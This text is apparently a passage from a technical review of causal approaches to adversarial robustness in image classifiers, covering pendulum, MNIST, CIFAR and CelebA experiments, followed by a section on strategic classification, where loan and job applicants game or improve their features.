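| Shadow length, random | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.9 | 82.4 |
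| Shadow position, random | 72.2 | 74.6 | 72.1 | 70.2 |
| PGD, limit of 8/255 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The children are clearly the more effective targets, as the theory predicts. The shadow is useful to a network that has to distinguish angles 0.9° apart, because near the middle of both ranges, moving the pendulum by one class changes the shadow's length by about 0.11 units. The attacker could change that length by up to 4 units, about 35 times as much. The pendulum itself does not move, so the altered picture contains conflicting evidence about its angle.

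### Why changing the light succeeded so often

The 75.3% success rate for the light is much harder to explain. Moving the light also moves the shadow as physics requires, so the result is an ordinary picture of a pendulum under a lamp. Cai and colleagues offer two explanations. The gradients may have led the attacker to weak spots in the classifier. The classifier, trained on the simulator's perfect pictures, may also make mistakes on the imperfect ones that the decoder produces.

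An experiment in their appendix helps compare the two explanations. They changed the causes at random and used the simulator instead of the decoder to draw the new pictures. Changing the light almost never succeeded, while changing the shadow still worked. When the decoder drew the pictures, random changes to the light, also made without gradients, had succeeded 57.7% of the time. The decoder therefore seems to account for most of the 75.3%, and the gradients for at most about 18 points.

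The transfer results support the same conclusion. Attacks on the light that used ResNet-50's gradients succeeded slightly more often against VGG-16 than against ResNet-50. If they had exploited a weakness specific to ResNet-50, they should have been less effective on another network, as PGD was. More likely, something in the decoded pictures misled all four networks. The gradients may have helped find light settings that the decoder renders especially badly.

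The decoder's errors may even have changed the true class, and an attack that moved the pendulum would not be valid. Suppose the decoder draws every pendulum half a degree away from its original angle. With classes 0.9° wide, this moves about 56% of the pictures into a neighbouring class, and a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on all of them. If the picture is 20 units wide with the pivot in the middle, moving the pendulum by the width of a whole class shifts its tip by only about half a pixel.

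A simple control would measure this effect by encoding and decoding each picture without changing it, then counting the errors. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned their encoder to reduce such reconstruction errors, but they do not report this control. If unchanged pictures were also misclassified about 58% of the time, the light attack would have done nothing. The higher rates for the shadow would still be evidence that changing it causes errors, since random changes to its length succeeded 84.2% of the time through the same decoder.

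Other results from generated images need similar caution. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which also uses the pendulum data, reports that edits follow the physics more consistently when the generator has the correct causal graph. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) tested chest X-ray classifiers by generating versions of each image with the patient's age or sex changed. An ordinary classifier's average loss rose from 0.444 on the real images to 0.594 on the generated ones. Part of that rise may come from reliance on age or sex and part from flaws in the generated images. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that their measures depend on the generator's realism and causal validity, and they advise checking the generator separately.

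The simulator result is also weaker support for Proposition 3 than it seems. Cai and colleagues kept the light within its original range of 45° to 90°, and it was already independent of the pendulum. Every attacked picture could therefore have appeared in the training data, and a classifier that does well on ordinary test pictures will do well on these. A light at 30° would be a tougher test, comparable to the shifted co-parents that made the ordinary network fail on the measurement data.

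The simulator test also did not include an attacker who searches for the worst case. Adding one would be easy and require no gradients, because the light's angle is a single number. Trying every tenth of a degree between 45° and 90° takes 451 pictures for each pendulum. If none of them fooled the classifier, there would be little left for the first of the two explanations to account for.

### Comparing the pendulum attacks with PGD

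The attacks in the table worked under different limits, so their success rates don't show that attacks through causes are far stronger than PGD. PGD, which succeeded against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.3% of the time, could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The causal attacks had a limit on the hidden causes but none on the pixels, so they could erase a dark shadow in one place and draw it in another. Cai and colleagues also found that relaxing the limit on the causes raised the causal attacks' success rate.

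The adversarially trained networks had been trained on PGD attacks with the same limit as in the test, so their resistance to PGD was expected, as was their lack of resistance to moving shadows. Even without a defence, VGG-16 withstood 99.2% of the PGD attacks computed on ResNet-50, which means that much of PGD's failure came from poor transfer rather than the defence.

A fairer comparison is with an attack that changes a picture's colours without a limit on pixel changes. When computed on ResNet-50, this attack fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 37.2% of the time and ordinary VGG-16 83.5% of the time. Changing the shadow's length did better, at 96.3% and 98.9%, but its lead was much smaller than its lead over PGD. Even this comparison favours the causal attacks, because only their pictures passed through the decoder. A researcher could remove that advantage by passing the recoloured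 pictures through the same encoder and decoder, or by drawing the moved shadows with the simulator.

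## Experiments on images whose causes must be learned

A simulator can draw a pendulum, but nobody has one for handwriting or faces. A causal classifier for such images has to learn from examples how the causes produce the picture, and so does anyone who wants to attack it by manipulating the causes. Zhang and colleagues began with an easy case, shifting MNIST digits vertically or horizontally. They knew the manipulation, but deep CAMA had to infer it.

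### Shifted digits

An ordinary network trained on centred digits loses accuracy as the digits move away from the centre. Adding vertically shifted digits to the training set made the network much more accurate on vertical shifts, but less accurate on horizontal shifts than a network trained only on centred digits. Training on horizontal shifts similarly reduced accuracy on vertical ones, and a network about twice as wide had the same problem.

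The harm was less consistent in a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image and should therefore handle shifts better. Training it on vertical shifts clearly reduced its accuracy on horizontal ones, but training it on horizontal shifts made little difference to its accuracy on vertical ones. Augmenting the data with one manipulation can therefore reduce accuracy on another, but doesn't always.

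Deep CAMA avoided the problem, since training on one kind of shift improved its accuracy on that kind without reducing its accuracy on the other. Zhang and colleagues also had the model infer the causes of a shifted digit and redraw it with m set to 0. The redrawn image showed the same digit, now centered. This is good evidence that the model had stored position in M and the digit's identity elsewhere, although it comes from inspecting examples and covers only a manipulation that was in the training data.

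After training on centred digits alone, deep CAMA was only slightly better than the ordinary network, as expected, since such training includes no manipulations. Zhang and colleagues say they do not claim that generative models are more robust to unseen manipulations without fine-tuning. The clear gains came when they fine-tuned the model on unlabelled digits with the same kind of shift as the test digits.

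They also describe the model as generalizing to vertical shifts after fine-tuning on horizontal ones. In the reverse experiment, the accuracy curves with and without fine-tuning overlap, so fine-tuning on one shift neither helped nor hurt accuracy on the other. This is still useful to a defender, who can adapt to the current manipulation without becoming more vulnerable to the next.

For fine-tuning, 1% of the shifted test images was enough, or about 100 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits, though Zhang and colleagues normally used half. As in the example X = Y + M, a manipulation that all the inputs share is easy to estimate. If a forger manipulated each cheque differently, the defender would have much more to learn.

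The conditional variational autoencoder and the information bottleneck from the reviewers' dispute nearly matched deep CAMA on vertical shifts but did worse than it against PGD. Both are discriminative classifiers, so this gap may come from deep CAMA's use of Bayes' rule rather than from its separate hidden variable M. A generative classifier with a single hidden variable would have been a better control.

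### Gradient attacks and the order of moves

FGSM and PGD reduced deep CAMA's accuracy much less than the ordinary network's, even though both models had trained only on clean digits. Fine-tuning on attacked images then raised deep CAMA's accuracy on such images by another 20 to 40 percentage points and left its accuracy on clean digits unchanged.

How much this gain matters depends on whether the attacker could respond to the fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues write that they evaluated accuracy "on the adversarial examples before and after finetuning", which suggests that they computed one set of attacked images on the original model and used it for both evaluations. They do not describe computing a new attack on the fine-tuned model.

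The example X = Y + M shows why this matters. The attacker sets M = 1, the defender refits the classifier and raises the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5, and accuracy returns to 100%. If the attacker then resets M to 0, every input is 0 or 1, the refitted classifier always outputs 0, and accuracy falls to 50%. The defender can refit again, and then the attacker can change M again. In the test of deep CAMA, the defender apparently moved last.

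Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on half of the manipulated test data for the shifts, but on all of it for the gradient attacks, so in the second case the model had already adapted to every image they scored it on. The fine-tuning didn't use the labels, so this isn't cheating, but a bank that has to accept or reject each cheque as it arrives can't wait for the whole batch.

FGSM adds noise in a direction that depends on the true class, so the noise itself may be a clue to the class. A model fine-tuned on thousands of such images might learn to use this clue, and its accuracy would then rise even if it had learned nothing more about the digits themselves. Testing the model on attacks computed from a different network would help show whether this happened.

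Randomness may have weakened the attacks too. Deep CAMA draws a random manipulation and several random styles each time it classifies an image, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. An attacker can average the gradient over many runs, but Zhang and colleagues used the standard attacks from a software library and do not report averaging.

Results on photographs were weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested only aeroplanes against frogs from CIFAR-10, because generative classifiers built on variational autoencoders got less than half of the clean images right with all ten classes. Deep CAMA reached 88.85% on clean images, compared with 95.60% for a convolutional network. It was again more robust to both attacks, and fine-tuning typically added 5 to 8 points. PGD with a limit of 0.2 per pixel, more than six times the usual 8/255, also defeated the fine-tuned model.

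Even this comparison may favour deep CAMA, which was trained on both clean images and images with added random noise. The paper doesn't mention training the convolutional network on noisy images. Such training can make any classifier less sensitive to small pixel changes, so it could explain some of the difference.

### The later record of generative classifiers

Li, who worked on deep CAMA, had earlier proposed a generative classifier with Bradshaw and Sharma. Other researchers had already tested that classifier more severely than deep CAMA was tested. It classifies an image much as deep CAMA does, by encoding the image once for each possible class, sampling several hidden codes, scoring how well each code reproduces the image, and averaging the scores.

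*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-evaluated this classifier and twelve other published defences, and found ways around all thirteen. The paper included this classifier because people had often suggested that generative models were more robust, and because the defence was complicated enough to be particularly hard to evaluate. The paper recommends simple attacks on a defence's most important parts, which for deep CAMA would include the score that measures how well each class explains the image.

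*CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested Deep CAMA on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, where it did badly. The table compares Deep CAMA with later generative classifiers from the same paper under AutoAttack, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy under AutoAttack, % |
|---|---|---|
| Deep CAMA | 32.19 | 3.38 |
| Score-based generative classifier | 95.04 | 0.00 |
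| Robust diffusion classifier | 89.85 | 75.67 |
| CausalDiff | 90.23 | 83.01 |

Deep CAMA's 3.38% is worse than random guessing, but the model gets only a third of clean images right, so it is a poor test of any idea about robustness. Zhang and colleagues had conjectured that a better generative model of photographs would make deep CAMA more robust. The score-based classifier is about as accurate on clean images as a good discriminative network, yet AutoAttack fooled it every time. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because the score-based classifier has no separate M. But it shows that a generative classifier can be accurate without being robust, so a better generative model may not help deep CAMA much.

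The other two classifiers in the table use diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise step by step. To classify an image, a diffusion classifier adds noise to it and checks which class label best helps the model remove the noise. The robust version first purifies the image, adjusting it slightly to make it more probable under the diffusion model. On the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, a plain diffusion classifier reached 39.06% accuracy under AutoAttack and the robust version 53.12%, while an undefended discriminative network scored zero. Diffusion classifiers are therefore somewhat robust even without purification, and purification makes them considerably more so.

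### CausalDiff and its test of the split

CausalDiff combines a diffusion model with a causal graph:

```
S → Y
S → X ← Z
```

S contains the features that determine the label, such as a horse's eyes, ears and nose. Z contains everything else that affects the image, including the colour of the coat and the background. Unlike deep CAMA's split, this one puts fixed and manipulable causes together in Z, so a defender doesn't have to specify what the adversary can set, but also can't re-estimate the manipulable causes while leaving the fixed ones unchanged.

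The training objective consists of four terms:

I(X; S, Z) + I(Y; S) − I(S; Z) − λ·I(X; S, Z)

I(A; B) is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term makes S and Z describe the image, and the second makes S predict the label. The third penalises overlap between S and Z, much like the independence penalty a NeurIPS reviewer suggested for deep CAMA. The last limits how much detail S and Z retain. At test time, CausalDiff purifies the image, searches for the S and Z that best reproduce it, and predicts the label from S alone.

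Zhang, Chen and colleagues also ran a small simulation close to the comparison the reviewer had asked for. They generated 2,000 examples from the graph and trained one model with separate S and Z and another with a single hidden variable for both. Under the strongest PGD attack, the model with separate variables kept at least 71.8% accuracy and the model with a single variable 61.4%. An ordinary discriminative network's accuracy fell to zero under an attack less than a fifth as large.

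This is the clearest evidence in these papers that splitting the hidden variable helps. But the data were generated by exactly the graph that the model assumes, and the split is between relevant and irrelevant features. The simulation did not stop the attacker from moving X to a point that a different S would have produced, where the original label would be wrong. The researchers could have checked for this because they generated the data.

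Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured what each part of the defence contributes on photographs. Under AutoAttack, purification followed by an ordinary classifier reached 74.61% accuracy, the causal model without purification reached 69.14%, and the two together reached 83.01%. Adding the causal model to purification therefore raised accuracy by about eight points.

CausalDiff's full score of 83.01% is nine points above the 73.71% of the leading model on RobustBench, but there are reasons to doubt this lead. CausalDiff's CIFAR-10 scores are all multiples of 1/512, which suggests that it was tested on 512 images. With a test that small, chance alone could move the full score by about three points either way. On CIFAR-100, CausalDiff leads the robust diffusion classifier by 3.13 points, or 16 images out of 512, but its accuracy on clean images is 15 points lower.

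A bigger concern is whether the attacks worked properly. CausalDiff purifies with random steps and then runs a search, so an attacker has trouble computing a useful gradient. The paper therefore also uses an attack designed for such defences, which approximates the steps it can't differentiate and averages over 20 random runs. CausalDiff scored 88.48% against this attack, higher than against AutoAttack, so the specialised attack was the weaker one. DiffPure, an earlier purification defence, scored 81.40% against the specialised attack and 53.12% against AutoAttack. With a gap that wide, it would be rash to assume either attack comes close to the worst case.

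A third attack, StAdv, distorts an image by moving its pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. It cut the accuracy of four standard adversarially trained networks to about 5% or less. CausalDiff without purification scored 91.21% with and without the attack. When an attack has no effect at all, it is more likely to have failed to find a useful direction than the defence is to be perfect.

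Most of these tests use limited pixel changes or small distortions, but one is closer to changing a cause in the scene. Zhang, Chen and colleagues added fog to images of German traffic signs. CausalDiff classified 86.13% of the foggy images correctly, and the best adversarially trained network 78.13%. CausalDiff already led by about five points on clear images (97.85% to 92.58%), so its advantage in coping with the fog itself was about three points.

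### Adversarial training with a causal graph

Other causal defences change how a discriminative network is trained. Their evaluations also use norm-bounded attacks, so they test whether causal ideas help against the usual attacks but provide little evidence about the causal definition of a valid attack.

In the graph of Zhang, Gong and colleagues, who proposed *CausalAdv*, content C and style S cause the image X, and only content causes the label Y:

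```
S → X ← C → Y
```

Content and style are independent but become correlated once someone observes the image, just as cancer and allergy, which can both cause a cough, become correlated once a doctor hears the patient cough. *CausalAdv* calls the resulting correlation between style and label spurious and attributes adversarial examples to it, because a network that relies on this correlation fails when an attacker changes it.

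The diagnosis is too sweeping. A reader who recognises someone's handwriting can better tell that person's 1s from their 7s. The link between style and label is real as long as the image leaves some doubt about the content. It harms the classifier only when it is badly learned or an attacker can change it.

The method adds a second classifier to standard adversarial training. This classifier predicts the label from the part of the network's internal representation that stands for style, and it is trained to be correct on both clean and attacked images. The aim is to make the link between style and label the same in both. If this addition is given zero weight, the method reduces to standard adversarial training. *CausAdv* (2024), a similarly named paper on detecting attacks, classes the method as a variant of standard adversarial training.

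Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the addition raised accuracy from 49.58% to 51.56%. It gave a similar gain when added to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's answers on clean and attacked images. In a smaller network, adding it to standard adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by about three percentage points.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that included the new training objective, but it lowered accuracy only from 51.82% to 51.68%. Running the ordinary PGD attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy to 48.05%, so the extra steps had a far larger effect than including the objective. An adaptive attack with 100 steps would have been a better test.

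The CausalDiff paper reports much lower AutoAttack scores for the two versions of *CausalAdv*, 24.36% and 8.76%. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so the most likely explanation is that the two groups tested differently trained networks. One of the networks in the CausalDiff paper was only 70.22% accurate on clean images, which suggests that it was poorly trained. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against the method, but they don't confirm the original gains either.

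Tang and his co-authors, whose graph runs from image to label, called their defence CiiV, for causal intervention by instrumental variable. It is meant to separate the image's real effect on the label from correlations due to a hidden common cause. An instrumental variable helps because it affects the label only through the image. CiiV creates one by sampling the image in a way that imitates the retina, which *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) describes as an intervention on the image itself. Training combines CiiV's own loss with the standard one, and according to *CausAdv*, this made networks more robust on CIFAR-10.

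CiiV's split doesn't match the split between M and Z either. A hidden common cause of image and label could be something an adversary can set, such as where someone takes a photograph, or something nobody can set, such as the climate an animal lives in. CiiV treats both as confounding to remove.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, use "causal" more loosely. Their method uses no causal graph and separates the foreground object from the background with a map of the regions that most affect a network's output. They start from defences that train on inverse adversarial examples, which are images altered to make the network *more* confident in the right class. They found that these alterations shift the network's attention from the object towards the background.

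Removing the background altogether is no solution, because some classes depend on it. Snow, for instance, is good evidence for a snowplough. Luo and colleagues therefore estimate for each image whether the background helps or misleads, and subtract its contribution only when it misleads. They replace the object with noise and see how a classifier's confidence in the right class changes:

b = (s⁺ − s⁻) / (s⁺ + s⁻ + ξ)

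Here s⁺ is the confidence lost by removing the object, s⁻ is the confidence gained, and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The background should stay when b is near 1 and go when b is near −1.

The formula is flawed because it mostly discards the size of a change in confidence. Confidence can't rise and fall at once, so either s⁺ or s⁻ is always zero, and b is nearly always close to 1 or −1. If removing the object lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.10 in one picture and from 0.90 to 0.85 in another, both get a score near 1. But in the second picture, the background alone is almost enough to produce the answer, which is the kind of dependence the method is meant to detect. A second network then learns to predict b from the image. Its predictions can fall between the extremes, but it can't recover a distinction that its training scores lack.

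The method still improved results slightly. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 54.56%, compared with 53.10% for the group's previous method, which always subtracted the whole background. Accuracy on clean images also rose by two points. Replacing the estimate for each image with fixed weights lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 52.99%, so the estimate seems to help despite the flawed formula.

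The table compares each defence with the closest alternative that its designers tested. All figures are for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255.

| Defence | What it separates | Accuracy, % | Closest alternative, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | Content and style | 51.56 | 49.58, standard adversarial training |
| CausalAdv with TRADES | Content and style | 54.09 | 52.46, TRADES |
| Adaptive Causal Alignment | Foreground and background | 54.56 | 53.10, always subtracting the background |
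| CausalDiff | Label-relevant and other features | 83.01 | 74.61, purification and an ordinary classifier |

Refinements to adversarial training typically gain one or two points. Such gains can occur even if the causal reasoning is wrong, since an extra training term can help in other ways, such as by reducing overfitting. *CausalAdv* offers some evidence of this. By the end of training, its lead over standard adversarial training under PGD had grown from 2.5 points to more than five, mainly because the standard network had got worse.

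None of these defences distinguishes what an adversary can set from what the adversary can't. A background that helps classify the training photographs may be the easiest part of the scene for an attacker to change, for example by parking a snowplough in a garage. AutoAttack perturbs both foreground and background, so distinguishing which of them an attacker could really control doesn't improve a defence's score on the test.

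### Attacks on faces through learned causes

Cai and colleagues attacked classifiers of real images. They trained networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for features such as gender and a receding hairline, to classify whether a person is young. They then changed five hidden variables of each face, using the same kind of encoder and decoder as for the pendulums and a causal graph from earlier research. The attacker could change each variable by up to 70% of its range, compared with 30% for the pendulums.

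The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Cai and colleagues designed all the attacks except the random changes against the ordinary ResNet-50, so the other columns show how well those attacks transfer.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | VGG-16 | VGG-16, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned causes, gradients | 75.8 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 47.2 |
| Learned causes, random | 25.9 | 25.8 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
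| Colour changes | 77.0 | 24.1 | 16.9 | 19.5 |
| PGD, limit of 8/255 | 100.0 | 0.5 | 51.2 | 0.2 |

The causal attack did worse than PGD against ResNet-50 itself. Cai and colleagues suggest that their causal graph is incomplete, which would leave the attacker with too few ways to change a face. The causal attack transferred better than PGD, but its lead was only 1.5 points against the ordinary VGG-16. The lead was large against the adversarially trained networks, which had been trained on PGD attacks but not on altered faces. With two classes, a success rate of about 50% means that the attacked network does no better than chance.

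These rates are error rates only if altering the picture doesn't change whether the person in it is young. Cai and colleagues report no check of this. They kept the variable for youth fixed in the model, but a learned variable may not capture everything that makes a face look young. If the model stores some wrinkles or grey hair together with the hairline, changing the hairline also changes the apparent age.

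The random changes give some reason for concern. They succeeded about a quarter of the time against all four networks, with a spread of only 1.3 percentage points, although only two of the networks had adversarial training. If the changes succeeded because of weaknesses specific to each network, the rates would probably differ more. We would expect such close rates if some of the faces really did look older or younger, or if the decoder blurred them in a way that misled every network. As with the pendulums, Cai and colleagues don't report how often the networks misclassify a face that is encoded and decoded without any change.

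The correct label can be hard to judge. In one example from Cai and colleagues, the attack made a balding man look more feminine but left his receding hairline. They suggest that the networks fail here because bald women are rare in the training data. That may be right, but people might also disagree about the age of such a face. Viewers could settle the matter by labeling three versions of each face: the original, the decoded copy without changes and the attacked copy. If their labels changed on the attacked copies as often as the networks' labels did, the attack would have changed the correct label rather than fooled the networks.

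Even then, whether the attack is valid would depend on what "young" means. If the label records a person's real age, changing the hairline can't alter it, so someone who wears a bald wig to buy alcohol has carried out a valid attack on an age checker. If the label records how old the person looks to an annotator, the hairline is one of its causes, so under the definition the attacker may not change it, and a network that changes its answer may be right.

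## Applicants and attackers in real systems

Hiding a receding hairline doesn't change a person's age, but finding a better-paid job may well make a loan applicant more likely to repay. If so, income is a cause of repayment, which is the target, and the change isn't a valid attack under Zhang and colleagues' definition. That is fair to the applicant, but it doesn't settle how the bank should respond. Banks, employers and universities regularly face such changes because people who know how a classifier works adapt to it.

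### Gaming and improvement

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) treat each adaptation to a classifier as an intervention in a causal graph. In their example, a software company filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Some applicants find out and contribute more. If skill leads people to contribute (Y → X), the extra contributions don't change anyone's skill, and the applicants are gaming the classifier. If contributing builds skill (X → Y), the applicants become more skilled by contributing more, which counts as improvement.

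In their model, a person with features x chooses the action a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), the classifier's score minus the cost of the change. The person's outcome afterwards is the counterfactual value of Y under the new features. The improvement that a classifier f encourages is the average change:

I(f) = E[Y after people adapt to f] − E[Y]

Miller and colleagues say that f encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and encourages gaming otherwise. I(f) is an average, so it can hide gaming. It is positive if 10 applicants in 100 become more skilled, even if another 60 pad their profiles. A classifier that nobody reacts to has an I(f) of zero, so it counts as encouraging gaming. Miller and colleagues also define improvement for people with given features, which is more useful to someone looking for attacks.

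It would be convenient if classifiers encouraged gaming exactly when they used features that don't cause Y. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample:

X := U_X
Y := X + U_Y
Z := Y + U_Z

The classifier's score equals Z, an effect of Y. Suppose changing X and Z together costs less than making the two changes separately. For one such cost function, (1.25a_X² − a_X·a_Z + a_Z²)/2, the best response is to raise X by 0.5 and Z by 1.25. Y then rises by 0.5, although the score does not use X.

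Their model leaves out a more ordinary way for this to happen, because a person's payoff counts only the changes they make directly. A student who studies more learns more and so scores higher on the exam. Exam scores are an effect of knowledge, but they encourage studying as long as cheating is harder. Whether people will game a feature therefore depends on how hard each change is to make, as well as on the graph.

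### Good incentives need causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues also proved that designing classifiers for improvement is at least as hard as finding the directions of the arrows in a causal graph. A general design method would take any data, any label and any measure of how hard each variable is to change, and either return a classifier that raises the label on average or report that none exists. Such a method could find the direction of a direct link between two variables, A and B, if B is the label and A is the only variable people can feasibly change. If A causes B, the method returns a classifier that raises B. If B causes A, changing A cannot raise B, so the method reports that no such classifier exists. Running the method once for each link would give the direction of every arrow in the graph.

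Observational data generally can't determine these directions, so the method needs another source of causal information. The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the effect on average. This can fail, for example if Y := εX and ε has mean zero.

The theorem concerns a method that works for every problem of this kind. If a bank finds one scheme that improves repayment among its own borrowers, it has learned far less than the whole graph. Good incentives are still possible under the theorem, since experiments can supply the missing knowledge.

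Applicants' reactions can supply some of it too. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) imagine a university whose records show that good school grades and expensive family cars both predict success. If the university gives weight to cars, families will rent better ones for visit day. The new students then do no better than their grades suggest, the correlation between cars and success weakens, and the next model gives cars less weight.

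For linear regression, Bechavod and colleagues proved that periodically refitting the model on all past data recovers the true effect of every feature, given enough people and a suitable rule for choosing between equally good fits. The proof assumes that people make real changes to their features. Cheating in an exam doesn't affect mastery, so it can't reveal what does. Changing one feature must also leave the others unchanged, which rules out cases like income and the debt-to-income ratio. The proof also assumes that the learner sees everyone's outcome, but a bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

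### Judging the answer after the change

Adversarial training compares the classifier's answer for a changed input with the original label. When people can change causes of Y, the right comparison is with the outcome after the change. For a person with noise u who moves from x to x′, the classifier h makes an error if

h(x′) ≠ Y(x′, u)

The table applies both comparisons to four invented loan applications.

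| What the applicant does | Would repay before | Would repay after | Bank's answer | Error by original label | Error by outcome after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a better-paid job | No | Yes | Approve | Yes | No |
| Finds a better-paid job | No | Yes | Reject | No | Yes |
| Forges a payslip | No | No | Approve | Yes | Yes |
| Takes an expensive short-term loan to swell their bank balance | Yes | No | Approve | No | Yes |

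The last case is awkward for the definition of a valid attack. The definition excludes it because the new debt is a cause of default, and by the original label the bank has made no mistake, but the bank still loses its money.

If someone sets only manipulable causes, Y stays the same and the two comparisons agree. The new test therefore extends the old one to causes of Y. It also handles the case where someone replaces the panda with a dog, since "dog" is the right answer for the new picture. The test doesn't show whether an adversary could have made the change, so a defender still needs a list of what the adversary can set.

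Its drawback is that it requires knowing Y after the change. A dataset of past loans records outcomes only for applicants as they were. To score a classifier on changed applications, a researcher must either know the equation for Y or let people adapt and wait for the outcomes.

### A classifier that applicants cannot fool

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, use this comparison to ask when a classifier should rely only on causes. Their graph has causal features X_c, spurious features X_s and a hidden variable U:

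```
X_c → Y ← U → X_s
```

In the loan example, income helps people repay, while education is correlated with repayment only because socioeconomic status affects both. A rejected applicant makes the cheapest change that gets the loan approved, as long as it costs no more than a budget δ.

They proved that some classifier using only X_c makes no errors once the budget is large enough. In their worked example, U is 0 or 1 with equal odds, and income is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Applicants with U = 1 repay if their income is at least −0.5, and those with U = 0 repay if it is at least 0, so income alone doesn't determine the outcome between −0.5 and 0.

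Suppose the bank approves everyone with an income of at least 0, and the budget δ is 0.5. Applicants with incomes between −0.5 and 0 raise them to 0, where everyone repays. Applicants below −0.5 can't reach 0, so they stay where they are, and the bank rightly rejects them. With a larger budget, some of them also reach 0 and repay. The bank makes no errors in either case.

The cut-off matters as much as the choice of feature. The table compares this classifier with two others at δ = 0.5. Góis and colleagues give the figures for the first two rows, and the third follows from their equations.

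| Classifier | Approved | Errors after people adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Income of at least 0 | 75% | 0% |
| Best linear fit to the old data, using both features | 87% | 16% |
| Income of at least −0.25 | 87.5% | 18.75% |

The third classifier uses only a cause of Y and still does worst. Applicants raise their income just far enough to reach −0.25, where half of them default. Before anyone adapts, every income cut-off between −0.5 and 0 has the same error of 12.5%, so the bank can't tell from the old data which one will work. In the second row, nobody games the spurious feature either, because raising income is an easier way to improve the score. The second classifier fails mainly because its boundary is too lenient.

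The strict cut-off forces one applicant in eight to earn more before the bank will approve them, even though they would have repaid anyway. On average, applicants prefer the lenient classifier fitted to the old data if defaulting does them no harm. If approval is worth 0.5 to them, they prefer the strict one once the harm from a default exceeds about 0.43.

#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires that income and U together fully determine the outcome, and that raising a causal feature never makes the outcome worse. There must be a level of the causal features above which everyone repays, and applicants must be able to reach that level within the budget. Applicants must also know the classifier, and the cost of a change must be its length under a norm.

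Most loans violate at least one of these conditions. Some borrowers with good incomes lose their jobs or fall ill, so no bank can expect zero error. More importantly for security, applicants must actually change their income, because lying about it on the form doesn't make them more likely to repay.

In the worked example, the guarantee holds for budgets of 0.5 or more, where 0.5 is the width of the ambiguous range. Góis and colleagues found that the same cut-off remains the best linear classifier for budgets down to one third, although it no longer avoids all errors. Below one third, the best classifier also uses the spurious feature.

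#### The trade-off when chance plays a part

When the outcome is partly random, Góis and colleagues split the loss after adaptation into the randomness of the outcome itself, the loss from not knowing U, and transfer error, which is the loss from having learned from people who had not yet adapted. The loss from not knowing U is higher for a classifier that ignores X_s, because X_s carries information about U. But a classifier that uses only causes has no transfer error, so its loss has an upper limit, while the loss of a classifier that uses every feature has none, because adaptation can change how X_s relates to U.

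"No limit" refers to the logarithmic loss, which grows without bound as a classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The share of wrong answers can't exceed 100%.

The absence of transfer error also depends on the graph having no arrow from U to X_c, yet socioeconomic status probably affects income. If it does, applicants who have just raised their income to the cut-off will tend to be worse off in other ways than people who earned that much all along. The repayment rate at that income then falls below the rate that a classifier using only causes has learned. The zero-error theorem still holds, because its cut-off is high enough that everyone above it repays, whatever their value of U.

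#### Tests on simulated applicants

Góis and colleagues checked the zero-error theorem on simulated applicants with one causal and one spurious feature, searching a grid of linear classifiers for the best one at each budget. As the budget grew, the best classifier gave the spurious feature less weight and eventually none. When applicants had a larger budget than the classifier was designed for, classifiers that used only the causal feature kept their accuracy, while those that also used the spurious feature lost some.

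The results also depended on how easy each feature was to change. The classifier that used the spurious feature had a far higher loss when that feature was much easier to change than the causal one, but using it gave a slight advantage when the causal feature was much easier to change.

A further test used real incomes and ages from a credit dataset, with simulated values for U and the repayments. The results were similar, but the spurious feature was age, which applicants can't change. The test shows that the results hold for a realistic spread of incomes, but it doesn't show how real applicants respond to a bank.

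### Sorting features by hand

Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, sort features into three kinds without using a causal graph. Immutable features, such as age, can't change. Changing improvable features, such as education, affects the true outcome. Manipulable features can be changed without affecting it. Their training method penalises errors after people change only the manipulable features and rewards approvals after people change only the improvable ones.

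The table gives the percentage of errors on four public datasets. "After" means that everyone has made their best change to the manipulable features.

| Data | Ordinary classifier, before | Ordinary classifier, after | Manipulable features left out, after | Chen and colleagues' method, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 29.5 | 34.7 | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Adult (income bracket) | 23.1 | 49.2 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
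| German credit | 30.9 | 39.3 | 36.1 | 34.2 |
| Spam | 7.1 | 38.9 | 10.2 | 14.7 |

This comes close to testing valid attacks on real data. The attacker sets only features that don't affect the outcome, so the original label is still correct. These attacks more than double the ordinary classifier's errors on Adult and raise them more than fivefold on spam. Leaving out the manipulable features removes the weakness but reduces performance, by almost nothing for card defaults and by over ten points on Adult. On spam, this simple remedy works better than the method designed to resist such attacks.

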